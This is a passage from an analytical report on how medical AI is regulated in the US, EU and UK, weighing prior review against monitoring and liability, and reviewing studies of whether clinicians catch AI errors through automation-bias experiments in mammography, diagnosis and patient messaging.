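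Individual consent is also hard to arrange for some tools. A patient can turn down Consent-GPT, but can hardly ask a ward to turn off its sepsis alert for one bed. The hospital should still tell patients about the alert. When patients cannot realistically refuse a tool, someone has to decide on their behalf, before they are exposed to it, that the risk is acceptable.

### When rules beat lawsuits

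*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), by the economist Steven Shavell, identifies four considerations for deciding whether society should control a danger by setting rules in advance or by making people pay for the harm they cause. Liability works better when the people creating the risk know more about it than a regulator does. It is also often cheaper to administer, because courts act only after an accident, while a regulator has to check careful people as well as careless ones. Regulation works better when those responsible could not pay for all the harm or would probably never be sued.

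Monitoring is separate from liability, and a regulator can order a company to monitor its system. But if nobody has to approve a system in advance, the prospect of paying for harm becomes one of the main reasons to be careful.

The last two considerations can be expressed as a formula. Let H be the harm that a fault is expected to cause, q the share of that harm for which victims successfully sue, and s the share of those claims that the company can pay. The company expects to lose q × s × H. Suppose that a fault in the invented alert would cause $2 million of harm a year, that victims would successfully sue for 5% of it, and that the company could pay in full. The company would expect to lose $100,000. A test that costs $300,000 and prevents the harm would be worthwhile for patients, but a company that considered only lawsuits would not pay for it.

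Knowledge favours liability to some extent, because the vendor understands its model better than the FDA does and the hospital knows its own patients. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing healthcare providers told the FDA that developers should be responsible for safety and performance because they are best equipped to evaluate their tools. These groups have an interest in someone else carrying the liability. But a vendor that has not tested its product at a hospital does not know how it will perform there either, which reduces its advantage over the FDA. Administrative cost also favours liability, particularly for low-risk tools that companies update often.

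A large hospital usually has the insurance and assets to pay damages, but a small vendor may not, which is a reason to keep prior review for small vendors. If a premarket study could bankrupt a start-up, as Innolitics says, that start-up could hardly pay damages for a series of deaths unless it had good insurance.

The strongest argument for prior review is that hospitals and vendors may both escape lawsuits when their software fails. If a sepsis alert misses a case, the family has no warning to ask about and may not know that the hospital uses such software. Even if they find out, they will struggle to prove that an earlier alert would have saved the patient, because many patients with sepsis die despite good care. The vendor, the hospital and the doctor can also blame one another.

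Monitoring could help by raising q. If a hospital had to publish its alert's miss rate, more families would learn that something had gone wrong. A confidential report to the vendor would raise q much less.

In a 1983 version of the article, Shavell concluded that activities that pose significant health hazards should be directly constrained in important ways. His companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), finds that society generally does best to use both liability and regulation, because regulators know too little to rely on rules alone and the threat of a lawsuit is too weak on its own. This theory was not developed for software and cannot be used to determine how much testing a sepsis alert needs, but it suggests that the case for dropping prior review is weakest where patients cannot tell that a system has harmed them.

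### What happened with drugs

Innolitics expects any serious manufacturer to monitor its product after launch anyway. Perhaps it will, but its incentive to collect evidence changes once the product is on sale. Before approval, good evidence lets a company start selling. After that, further evidence may bring new customers, but it may also force the company to withdraw the product.

Drug regulation is one test of this worry. In 1992, during the AIDS epidemic, the FDA introduced accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease based on early evidence, such as shrinking tumours, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company generally has to confirm the benefit in later trials.

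In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department examined 278 accelerated approvals and found that 104 still had incomplete confirmatory trials. For 35 of the 104, at least one trial had passed its original completion date. Four had trials more than five years late, including one that was nearly twelve years late. Most of the unfinished trials were not yet overdue, so companies were not just ignoring their promises to complete them, but long delays were possible.

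Completed trials did not always show that the drugs helped. Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff reported in 2024 on 46 uses of cancer drugs to which the FDA had given accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, confirmatory trials had shown that 20 of them (43%) lengthened patients' lives or improved their quality of life. The FDA had converted 29 to regular approval, sometimes on weaker measures such as slower tumour growth. Ten had left the market and seven were still unresolved.

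Even clear evidence may not end sales quickly. In 2011, the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth. A large trial showed in 2019 that it did not work, but the FDA did not withdraw approval until 2023. In December 2022, Congress had changed the law to let the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before accelerated approval and to make withdrawal faster.

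The comparison with AI is imperfect. A hospital already records much of the data needed to monitor an alert, so monitoring should be cheaper than a new drug trial and could begin on the first day. But ordinary monitoring lacks the comparison group that most confirmatory trials have, so a company could deliver every monitoring report on time without showing that its software improved patients' outcomes. Patients and doctors may also be reluctant to join a randomised trial once they can get the product without one.

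The idea has an older precedent in medical devices. Lenz points to existing FDA guidance that allows data collected after sale to settle remaining questions about a device's effectiveness, but adds that the agency's device centre has been reluctant to allow this in practice. Given the record with drugs, that reluctance seems reasonable unless the company has the later study funded and running before it starts selling the device.

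## Where does the law already accept less prior review?

In 2016, Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which narrowed the legal definition of a device to exclude certain programs that advise clinicians, so the FDA no longer regulates them as devices. The exemption applies only if a clinician can check the advice, so Congress in effect accepted clinician supervision in place of prior review.

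### Software that advises clinicians

The exemption is in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A software function has to meet four criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about the patient or from sources such as studies and guidelines.
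3. It supports a health care professional, or gives them recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they do not have to rely mainly on the software when deciding about a patient.

The first criterion keeps software that reads medical images under device law, and the third does the same for software that advises patients directly. The fourth replaces prior review with the doctor's own check. Suppose a program recommends an antibiotic and shows the doctor the patient's culture result, allergies and kidney function, along with the guideline it followed. The doctor can go through the same steps and reach their own view. A risk score built from 200 variables is much harder to check, because even a doctor who can see all 200 cannot work out whether the estimate should be 37%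 or 20%.

A company decides whether its product qualifies and does not have to tell the FDA. Since a qualifying product is not a device, the company also has no duty under the device rules to report injuries or malfunctions. Congress therefore dropped prior review without requiring monitoring. It did not quite require supervision either, because the software only has to make clinician review possible, and the exemption holds even if no clinician does the review. The FDA can bring a function back under device law if it finds that serious harm is reasonably likely, but it will struggle to find this out without injury reports.

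In January 2026 the FDA issued new guidance on how it interprets the criteria. Under its 2022 guidance, software that gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options generally counted as a device. The FDA was worried about automation bias, because a doctor can accept a single answer with less thought than a choice between several. The FDA now offers enforcement discretion (a stated intention not to enforce a requirement that legally applies) to software that gives a single recommendation, as long as only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

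Under the old position, a company could avoid review by adding options that no sensible doctor would choose. But the new position depends on the company being right that only one option is appropriate. If the software wrongly leaves out a second appropriate option, the doctor sees no sign of it.

The FDA was less lenient about time-critical decisions. It now considers urgency mainly under the fourth criterion, because a clinician who must act within minutes is unlikely to have time to review the software's reasoning. The hypothetical sepsis alert would therefore probably still be a device, but a program that helps a doctor choose between antibiotics on the third day, when the laboratory results are back, might not be.

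Legal 500's *What Investors Should Be Asking Before They Fund An AI-Enabled Medtech Company* (2026) warns that one new feature or marketing claim can change a product's legal position even if the technology stays the same.

### The FDA's discussion paper

A generative assistant can meet the four criteria at the start of a conversation but no longer meet them by the end. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary of the August discussion paper, describes a tool that begins with general information and becomes more directive as the conversation continues. The FDA is looking for a way to judge such products.

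The FDA states that the discussion paper is neither draft nor final guidance, proposes no change in policy, and does not set out what evidence companies will have to submit. The exemption for decision support is also unchanged.

The FDA's first idea is to place each software function on two axes. One axis covers what the function does and how independently it acts, and Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four positions on it:

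- information that does not direct anyone to act, such as a score for the risk of a future cardiovascular event
- information that directs an action, such as a strongly worded recommendation to go to an emergency department
- an action that the software takes under a health professional's supervision
- an action that the software takes entirely on its own

The other axis is how severe the harm would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Innolitics gives some of the FDA's examples. Advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low and advice on adjusting insulin ranks high, although the software only supplies information in both cases. Among autonomous functions, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

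Several things could move a function up the scale. WSGR, another law firm, explains that the same output may carry a different risk for a patient than for a doctor, or for a generalist than for a specialist. A measurement that the user cannot check may be risky even if it comes with no instruction. The FDA sensibly considers an instruction to be an instruction even when "talk to your doctor" is added to it. It would count it as an error if a tool sent people to hospital unnecessarily or failed to send them when they needed to go.

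If the invented sepsis alert used a generative model, it could fall into three of the grid's four positions with the same accuracy. It could display a 40% risk, tell the doctor to start antibiotics, or order the blood tests itself under the doctor's supervision. The grid doesn't include how often the software is wrong, which the testing would have to establish.

The grid also ranks an action as lower risk if a professional supervises it than if the AI takes it autonomously. The FDA is considering whether to scale its evidence requirements to risk, so a company might need less evidence if a doctor supervises the product, whether or not the company promises to monitor it. But Covington points out that the FDA has not said how much scrutiny each part of the grid would bring, or how the grid fits with the three existing risk classes for devices.

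### What the FDA would test, and what it might leave until later

Testing before sale would have two stages. In the first, benchmarking, the company would run the product through standard tests of safety, clinical skill and performance across different conditions. In the second, clinical confirmation, it would show that the product works with real or realistic patients, perhaps in a silent trial. The FDA would want tests of the finished product, not just the foundation model, because the prompts, safeguards and interface that a company adds can all change how the model performs.

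It is less clear what the product should be compared with. WSGR reports that for open-ended answers the FDA is considering a reference standard, a panel of qualified clinicians, or the performance of clinicians in ordinary practice. It also asks whether the comparison should sometimes be the care a patient would otherwise get, which might be a long wait for a specialist or no care at all. The choice could decide whether a product passes. To use invented figures, a tool that misses 10% of emergencies looks dangerous compared with a panel of experts who miss 2%, but it might look good compared with a three-week wait. Comparing the tool with the wait is fair only if the patients who use it would otherwise have had to wait.

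Alongside its question about accepting "greater premarket uncertainty", the FDA suggests three kinds of monitoring: repeating the benchmark on a schedule and after changes, having independent clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and looking for signs that performance has worsened. The manufacturer would be responsible, according to MedTech Dive, although hospitals, clinicians and insurers might also have a role.

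This leaves open how much uncertainty would be acceptable and what would happen to a product whose monitoring results were bad. The second omission is probably more important, because monitoring a device would achieve little if the FDA could not act quickly on the results. Congress had to change the law to make it easier to withdraw drugs with accelerated approval.

Lawyers and consultants disagree somewhat about whether the FDA could do all this under existing law. Lenz thinks the ideas about testing before sale fit existing processes, while the monitoring might need new powers. Mondaq's *FDA’s Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* concludes that the approach as a whole would almost certainly need changes to the law. The FDA would accept weaker evidence in exchange for monitoring, so it would be risky to relax the testing first and hope that Congress supplied the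 powers later.

Formal policy may be some way off. Rick Abramson, who runs the FDA's digital health centre, has said that the goal is "formal policy guidance", Mondaq reports. But Covington notes that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and that important guidance followed only years later. In the meantime, the agency made policy through individual decisions. In 2020 it accepted the first plans for changing a device after approval, several years before Congress authorised them. It could also make policy on monitoring product by product.

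ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* describes the PATIENT AI Act, a draft bill from Senator Bill Cassidy that would let the FDA evaluate software changes on a rolling basis. This would speed up the review of new versions but not necessarily remove it. Cassidy has asked for comments by 1 December 2026.

### Who supports the trade?

The FDA's deadline for comments was 19 October 2026. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the more than 500 comments RAPS counted came from patients, healthcare providers and device companies. The count does not show which side had more support, because a comment can favour monitoring and also oppose any reduction in testing.

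Innolitics supports the trade most enthusiastically. It told companies that if they had time for only one of the FDA's 26 questions, they should answer the one about accepting more uncertainty. The American Hospital Association is open to a limited version of the trade, while the American College of Radiology's requests would mostly add to the existing checks.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes as a way of thinking about risk, but does not want the FDA to turn them into a new classification system. It complains that the line between informing and directing is unclear, so two companies could describe similar products differently. It wants objective criteria with worked examples, and warns that sharp boundaries would lead companies to design products around the grid instead of the actual risk. This criticism is fair, because a company could move the sepsis alert to a lower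 position on the grid by changing "start antibiotics" to "sepsis risk 92%", although a doctor might well respond to both messages in the same way.

The Chamber also makes a weaker request, that the axis for consequences account for whether a human reviews the output before it affects the patient, and how qualified that reviewer is. For software that takes action, the first axis already gives credit for a supervising professional. Counting the same doctor on both axes would lower the risk rating twice, though the doctor would be no better at catching errors.

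The AMA, the largest association of American doctors, has called for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports innovation. Almost everyone in the debate could agree with that position, so it does not settle whether the FDA should accept weaker evidence.

Outside the formal comments, MedTech Dive interviewed Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, who was pleased that the FDA was paying attention to monitoring because she thinks current standards are too loose. She said vendors should make sure their products keep working, and that in her experience they do not always do so. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a group for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health. Neither is offering to give up prior review in exchange for more oversight.

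### TEMPO

The FDA is already testing the trade on a small scale. In December 2025 it announced a pilot called TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes) for digital products that help people manage chronic conditions. Companies apply to take part, and the FDA planned to choose up to about ten for each of four areas of care, including heart and metabolic disease, muscle and joint pain, and mental health.

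The FDA uses enforcement discretion on certain requirements, including authorisation before sale, for the companies it selects for the pilot. In return, the companies must collect and report data on how their products perform in real use. The pilot is linked to a Medicare payment programme called ACCESS, which pays providers partly according to whether patients reach measurable health targets, so the companies also have a financial reason to show results.

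MedTech Dive reports that the pilot includes generative products. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy over the phone through an AI voice agent. A spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised any generative AI device, so some patients may be using such products through a pilot before any has passed the normal review. (Innolitics would presumably dispute the spokesperson's statement, because it counts UpDoc's cleared product as a language-model device. The department may not count a product in which a fixed protocol makes the medical decisions.)

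Data from ordinary use could show whether patients drop out, complain or get worse, and could reveal a serious fault fairly quickly if people report it. They are weaker evidence that a product works, because people often seek help for depression when they feel at their worst, and many would improve over the next few months anyway. Suppose 50 of 100 patients improve with an AI therapist. If 40 would have improved without it, the product helped 10, but a company with no comparison group would see only the 50. The FDA could ask for a comparison group, perhaps patients on a waiting list.

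The pilot has some protections that a general change in the rules would lack. The FDA chooses the participants and limits their number, and it can end its enforcement discretion without going through a long withdrawal case to prove that a product is unsafe. Selecting the participants is also a kind of prior review, though much lighter than the usual one.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has gone further by letting software do something that normally requires a doctor. In January 2026 the state and the company Doctronic announced a pilot in which an AI system renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. The pilot covers about 190 common drugs and excludes those with a high risk of misuse, such as opioid painkillers and stimulants for attention deficit disorder. The software asks the patient about their condition and other medicines, then renews the prescription or passes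 the case to a doctor.

The pilot depends on a 2024 state law that lets Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy agree to relax state rules for a company while it tests a product. The state can relax its own rules about who may prescribe, but it cannot waive federal device law. Under the FDA's proposed grid, software that renews a prescription without a doctor would be in the most autonomous position.

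Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before they take effect. The software then handles renewals in that class on its own, and doctors check a share of them afterwards. The state decided in advance how many cases must come before this switch from clinician supervision to sampled review.

If the doctors find no dangerous renewals in 250 cases, the rule of thumb applied earlier to test conversations gives 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1.2%, or 120 in every 10,000 renewals. Ruling out a rate as low as 1 in 1,000 would take twelve times as many cases. The requirement to start again for each drug class helps, since an error about blood thinners may not show up among blood pressure drugs. But 250 cases will reveal only fairly common faults, so the later checks have to find the rarer ones.

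Before the pilot, Doctronic reported that its system's treatment plans had matched those of doctors in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases, and differed in four. This is encouraging, but renewing a prescription is a different task. Somebody has already chosen the drug, and the danger is that something has changed since then. For example, a patient's kidneys may have got worse, so that the usual dose is now too high. The software can detect this only if the patient knows about it or the record contains a recent test.

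The case for the pilot is still reasonable. Many patients stop taking a drug because they run out and cannot get an appointment, and for someone with high blood pressure that can be more dangerous than a renewal without a careful review. Doctronic also has malpractice insurance that covers the AI system, so an injured patient would have a better chance of collecting damages than from an uninsured start-up. To judge the pilot, the state would need to compare patients who used the system with similar patients who did not, and count gaps in treatment as well as harmful renewals.

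### The European Union

European law generally adds supervision and monitoring to prior review without reducing the review. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, most software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has designated to assess products. The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that need such a certificate.

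Three articles of the Act cover what happens during use, but a company still needs certification however well it complies with them. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop the systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or override an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use the system, such as hospitals, to assign oversight to competent and trained people, monitor the system, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If they think the system may present a risk, they must suspend its use and tell the provider. Article 72 requires the provider to have a plan for collecting and analysing data on the system's performance throughout its life.

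The EU has postponed these duties, however. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that a set of amendments known as the Omnibus had entered into force and moved the dates for high-risk systems. The new date is 2 December 2027 for uses that the AI Act itself lists as high-risk, such as triage of emergency patients, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, including medical devices.

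Medical devices therefore still need their certificates, but a law has delayed the AI Act's rules on supervising and monitoring them. The FDA is considering nearly the reverse. The Medical Device Regulation still requires surveillance after sale, but its requirements do not deal specifically with problems such as automation bias. In December 2025 the European Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a different part of the AI Act, where most of the Act's high-risk requirements would no longer apply to them directly. Device makers had complained about having to satisfy two overlapping laws.

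European law accepts less outside review in two places. For most of the uses the AI Act lists, including emergency triage, the provider assesses its own compliance. A triage system that is also a medical device may still need review by a notified body under the device rules.

The other is an exemption in Article 5(5) of the Medical Device Regulation for devices that a hospital makes and uses itself. The hospital does not need a notified body, but it has to meet the general safety requirements, run a quality management system, and explain why no equivalent product on the market would meet its patients' needs. It must also review its experience of using the device and correct any problems. If the invented hospital were in France and built its own sepsis alert, it might use this route. It could not then sell the alert to another hospital, which keeps both bad and good designs from spreading.

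### The United Kingdom

The UK's 2026 moves towards conditional authorisation are closer to the FDA's idea. A conditional authorisation lets a product into use before all the evidence is available, on terms the company must meet to keep it in use. The regulator still reviews the product first, but accepts less evidence at that stage and demands more later.

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates both drugs and devices in the UK, can approve a drug for a serious unmet need on early data. The approval lasts for a year at a time, and the company can keep selling the drug only if the MHRA renews the approval. A similar rule for AI would help to avoid the late trials seen under accelerated approval in the United States, because the company would lose by delaying its trials. The regulator could also stop a product's sale without having to prove that it had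 failed.

An expiry date would work less well for software that a hospital depends on, because the regulator would be under pressure to renew the authorisation even if the evidence was late. From the start, hospitals would need a plan for working without the system.

The MHRA has also made some preparations for stricter monitoring. Since June 2025, device makers in Great Britain have had to follow stronger rules on monitoring devices after sale, including deadlines for reporting serious incidents. The MHRA's AI Airlock, a testing programme that began in 2024, brings companies and regulators together to work through difficult cases before products reach general use. In September 2025 the MHRA set up a National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare to advise on new rules, including how companies, hospitals and clinicians should share responsibility once a product is in use.

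## Can clinicians catch an AI system's errors?

The US exemption for decision support and the FDA's proposed grid both assume that clinicians will often notice when the software is wrong. Researchers have tested this assumption in mammography, diagnosis, patient messages and colonoscopy, and the results vary a good deal by task.

### Two layers of error

The number of errors that reach patients depends on how many the software makes and on the share of them that clinicians miss:

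errors that reach patients = errors the software makes × share that clinicians miss

The hypothetical sepsis alert misses 10 cases a week. If doctors find 70% of those cases unaided, 10 × 0.3 = 3 patients go without prompt treatment. If the lack of an alert reassures doctors and they find only 40%, 6 do, even though the software is just as accurate.

A hospital should also compare these results with those of doctors working without the alert. The table assumes that these doctors would find 70% of the 50 sepsis cases.

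| Invented week with 50 sepsis cases | Found after an alert | Found without an alert | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No software | 0 | 35 | 15 |
| Alert, doctors as watchful as before | 40 | 7 | 3 |
| Alert, doctors less watchful | 40 | 4 | 6 |
| Alert, doctors less watchful and ignoring a quarter of correct alerts | 30 | 4 | 16 |

Automation bias alone doesn't make the alert a bad idea, because doctors it makes less watchful still miss far fewer cases than doctors without the software. But if they also ignore a quarter of the correct alerts, the hospital does slightly worse than it would with no software. This could easily happen, because about seven in ten alerts are false, and doctors who get used to dismissing false alerts will probably dismiss some correct ones.

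The formula is also too simple because the two numbers affect each other. A more accurate system gives doctors fewer reasons to doubt it, so they may catch a smaller share of its errors. If the company halves the alert's misses to 5 a week, but doctors then find only 40% of them instead of 70%, 5 × 0.6 = 3 patients a week still go without prompt treatment, as many as before. The cases that software misses may also be the hardest for doctors to spot, in which case 70% is too optimistic.

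### When the software gives no warning

The invented fall from 70% to 40% is close to a real one. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service (NHS), with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms while cameras tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same mammograms with a commercial AI tool, which marked any area that scored at least 10 out of 100 for suspicion.

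The 60 cases included 14 cancers that the tool had not marked. The readers' median sensitivity for these was 71% without AI and 39% with it, so a typical reader found ten of the 14 alone but only five or six with the tool. Everyone read the cases without AI first. If they remembered any six weeks later, their second-round results should have improved, which makes the fall more worrying.

The readers handled false alarms better. On 14 normal mammograms that the tool had wrongly marked, the share that readers correctly judged normal rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal case in which the tool marked three areas, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something for recall when they worked alone, but two did when they could see the AI's marks, perhaps because the low scores reassured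 them.

Alternatively, the readers may have become less willing to recall anyone in the second round, which would produce both more missed cancers and fewer false alarms. The eye tracking modestly supports the idea that they searched less. On the cancers that the tool missed, their eyes settled on 0.44 points a second with AI and 0.47 without it, a small difference compared with the fall in sensitivity.

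The experiment shows that false reassurance from the tool can mislead experienced readers. But nearly half of the tool's 60 outputs were wrong, far more than in real screening, so the results can't be used to estimate how many cancers readers would miss in practice.

Taib and colleagues advise companies to set their tools' thresholds to miss fewer cancers, since readers may dismiss the extra false alarms. But these alarms take time to review. Readers took a median of 25 seconds over cases with no marks and 34 seconds over those with four or more. The same change to the sepsis alert would add to the 95 false alerts a week, and doctors might then ignore more of the correct ones.

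Clinicians cannot review an alert that the system never raises. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes a sepsis model from Epic, a medical records company, that hundreds of US hospitals used before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it detected 33% of sepsis cases and that 12% of its alerts were correct. Clinicians had been using it routinely without recognising how poorly it performed.

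### When the software gives wrong advice

A clinician at least has something to examine when the software gives wrong advice. Sánchez recounts a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings for mammograms and falsely told them that the suggestions came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Among the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

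This is partly a problem with advice in general. In another experiment Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether it was labelled as coming from an AI system or a human expert. But a human expert usually advises on a few patients at a time and is easier to question.

Training might help doctors resist an AI system's errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues from the summer of 2025, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on language models, which included how to evaluate their output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to work through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half were offered the recommendations unchanged, while for the other half the researchers had put serious errors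 into three of the six. About 70% of the doctors in each group consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

Doctors who received unchanged advice gave the right diagnosis as their first choice in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for doctors whose advice contained planted errors in half the cases. The adjusted gap was 18 percentage points (95% confidence interval 10 to 27). This gap understates the effect of a wrong recommendation because the second group's other cases came with good advice. If both groups did equally well with good advice, the second group was right in about 62% of the cases with a planted error. On that assumption, these doctors often resisted bad advice but still got more than a third of those diagnoses wrong, compared with about a tenth when the advice was sound.

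Every participant in the trial had taken the course, so the results don't show that it was useless. The trial also had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether wrong advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did make this comparison. Correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, while wrong advice made them less accurate than they were without AI.

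Experience seems to give some protection against automation bias. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 radiology residents, the more advanced trainees had much lower odds of this bias. The size of the difference is very uncertain because there were so few participants, and the residents read written descriptions instead of images. The Dratsch experiment suggests that the protection is only partial.

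Studies from around 2023 found that clinicians often failed to recognise biased models even when they could see explanations of the models' answers. Researchers had hoped for some years that such explanations would help clinicians catch errors. *Health AI, System Performance, and Physicians in the Loop* (Price, 2024) describes work by Himabindu Lakkaraju and Chiara Farronato in which doctors outperformed the model alone only when they received substantial and accurate explanations. When explanations were brief, or long but only somewhat accurate, doctors did worse than the model alone. One difficulty is that many methods produce an approximate explanation after the model has made its prediction, and a convincing approximation can make a wrong answer more persuasive.

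### Editing drafts in half a minute

Clinicians may pay much less attention to a wrong sentence in a patient message than to a wrong diagnosis in a six-case test. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care doctors from the Baltimore and Washington area edited AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained errors. On average the doctors missed two thirds of these, and only one doctor dealt with all four. At least 13 of the 20 missed the error in each faulty draft.

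With a miss rate of two thirds, review removes only a third of the errors. If 2% of drafts contained a harmful mistake, about 13 in every 1,000 patients would still receive a message containing one after a doctor had approved it. Even so, 90% of the doctors called the drafts trustworthy and 75% called them safe to use.

Lack of time may explain some of this. *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages* reports that primary care doctors typically spend an hour and a half a day on about 150 inbox messages, or 36 seconds per message, though presumably many need no reply. According to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*, researchers at New York University found that drafts saved about 20 seconds per reply. Opening the patient's record to check one claim in a draft could easily take longer than that, so a clinic that introduced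 drafts to save time has a reason not to encourage careful checking.

AI-drafted replies to patients may not save work even when clinicians check them only lightly. *AI drafts for patient portal replies*, from the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health, describes a 2026 analysis of more than 146,000 primary care conversations. The Dartmouth-led researchers concluded that drafts do not consistently reduce clinicians' work and can add to it. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in real pilots made little use of such drafts and nearly always had to edit those they used. But frequent editing doesn't show that clinicians catch medical errors, since a doctor can shorten a reply and soften its tone without noticing that the dose is wrong.

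### Where clinicians do better

Clinicians are better at correcting notes made by speech recognition. *For the record*, a review of software that turns speech into clinical notes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. About an eighth remained, compared with two thirds in the message experiment. A doctor who has just seen the patient remembers the conversation, so a wrong drug name stands out. Missing information is harder to spot because nothing on the page looks wrong. Checking also takes time. In simulations, clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each AI-generated draft note, a large part of a short appointment.

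The best evidence that clinicians and AI can work well together comes from MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial. Researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to standard reading, in which two radiologists examine each mammogram, or to reading supported by AI. Sánchez reports that radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and that their reading workload was 44% lower. Cancers found between screening rounds were slightly less common with AI (1.55 per 1,000, compared with 1.76), although that difference could be due to chance.

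Those later cancers include any that both the software and the radiologist missed. The trial therefore measured, in effect, how often the two layers failed together in real patients, and that rate did not get worse. The trial does not show that the radiologists were good at catching the software's errors. They might have been as easily misled as the readers in the eye-tracking experiment, but the tool was accurate and rarely gave them false reassurance, so missing a high share of its errors would have done little harm.

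Other mammography studies have found benefits. RSNA (2025) reports an eye-tracking study in which AI improved radiologists' accuracy and helped them concentrate on suspicious areas. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the breast radiologist Pesapane describes a July 2026 study in which AI brought general radiologists' cancer detection rate closer to that of breast specialists. Pesapane also warns against generalising from such results. US radiologists widely adopted an older kind of computer-aided detection, but later studies of hundreds of thousands of women did not find the benefit its supporters had expected.

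The results are weaker when doctors have to assess a whole diagnosis. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 US doctors worked through difficult written cases with or without access to GPT-4. Their median scores were 76% with it and 74% without, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors evidently did not make full use of a model that outperformed them on this test. The researchers proposed that some doctors dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but did not test this. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a later trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved doctors' performance.

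A supervising doctor can therefore replace right answers with wrong ones, as well as correct wrong ones. The formula at the start of the section leaves this out because it includes only the software's errors. If a system is more accurate than the doctor supervising it, and the doctor cannot tell which of its answers are wrong, each override is more likely to do harm than good.

Sánchez plausibly suggests that the difference between tasks arises because a radiologist can check a marked spot on a scan by looking at it, whereas checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Nobody has tested this directly, but it would also explain why doctors correct misheard words more reliably than wrong medical claims in a draft reply.

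If doctors have difficulty checking AI advice, helping them check it should improve supervision. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 AI-trained doctors, tested this. The doctors assessed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers had again put errors into three of the recommendations. One group also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating produced by three other language models and a green, amber or red light. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

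This is encouraging, but it tests the addition of a second layer of software. The planted errors may have been unusually easy for the other models to spot because they were not a language model's own mistakes. If the models share a misconception, all three may approve the same wrong answer, and a green light could then make the doctor more confident in it. A trial with naturally occurring errors would be a better test.

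### Do clinicians lose the skill to check?

A supervisor who relies on software for long enough may become worse at the task. The best evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. In a randomised trial of 685 patients, software that marked suspicious areas on the screen raised this rate from 40.4% to 54.8%, mostly by helping doctors find small adenomas.

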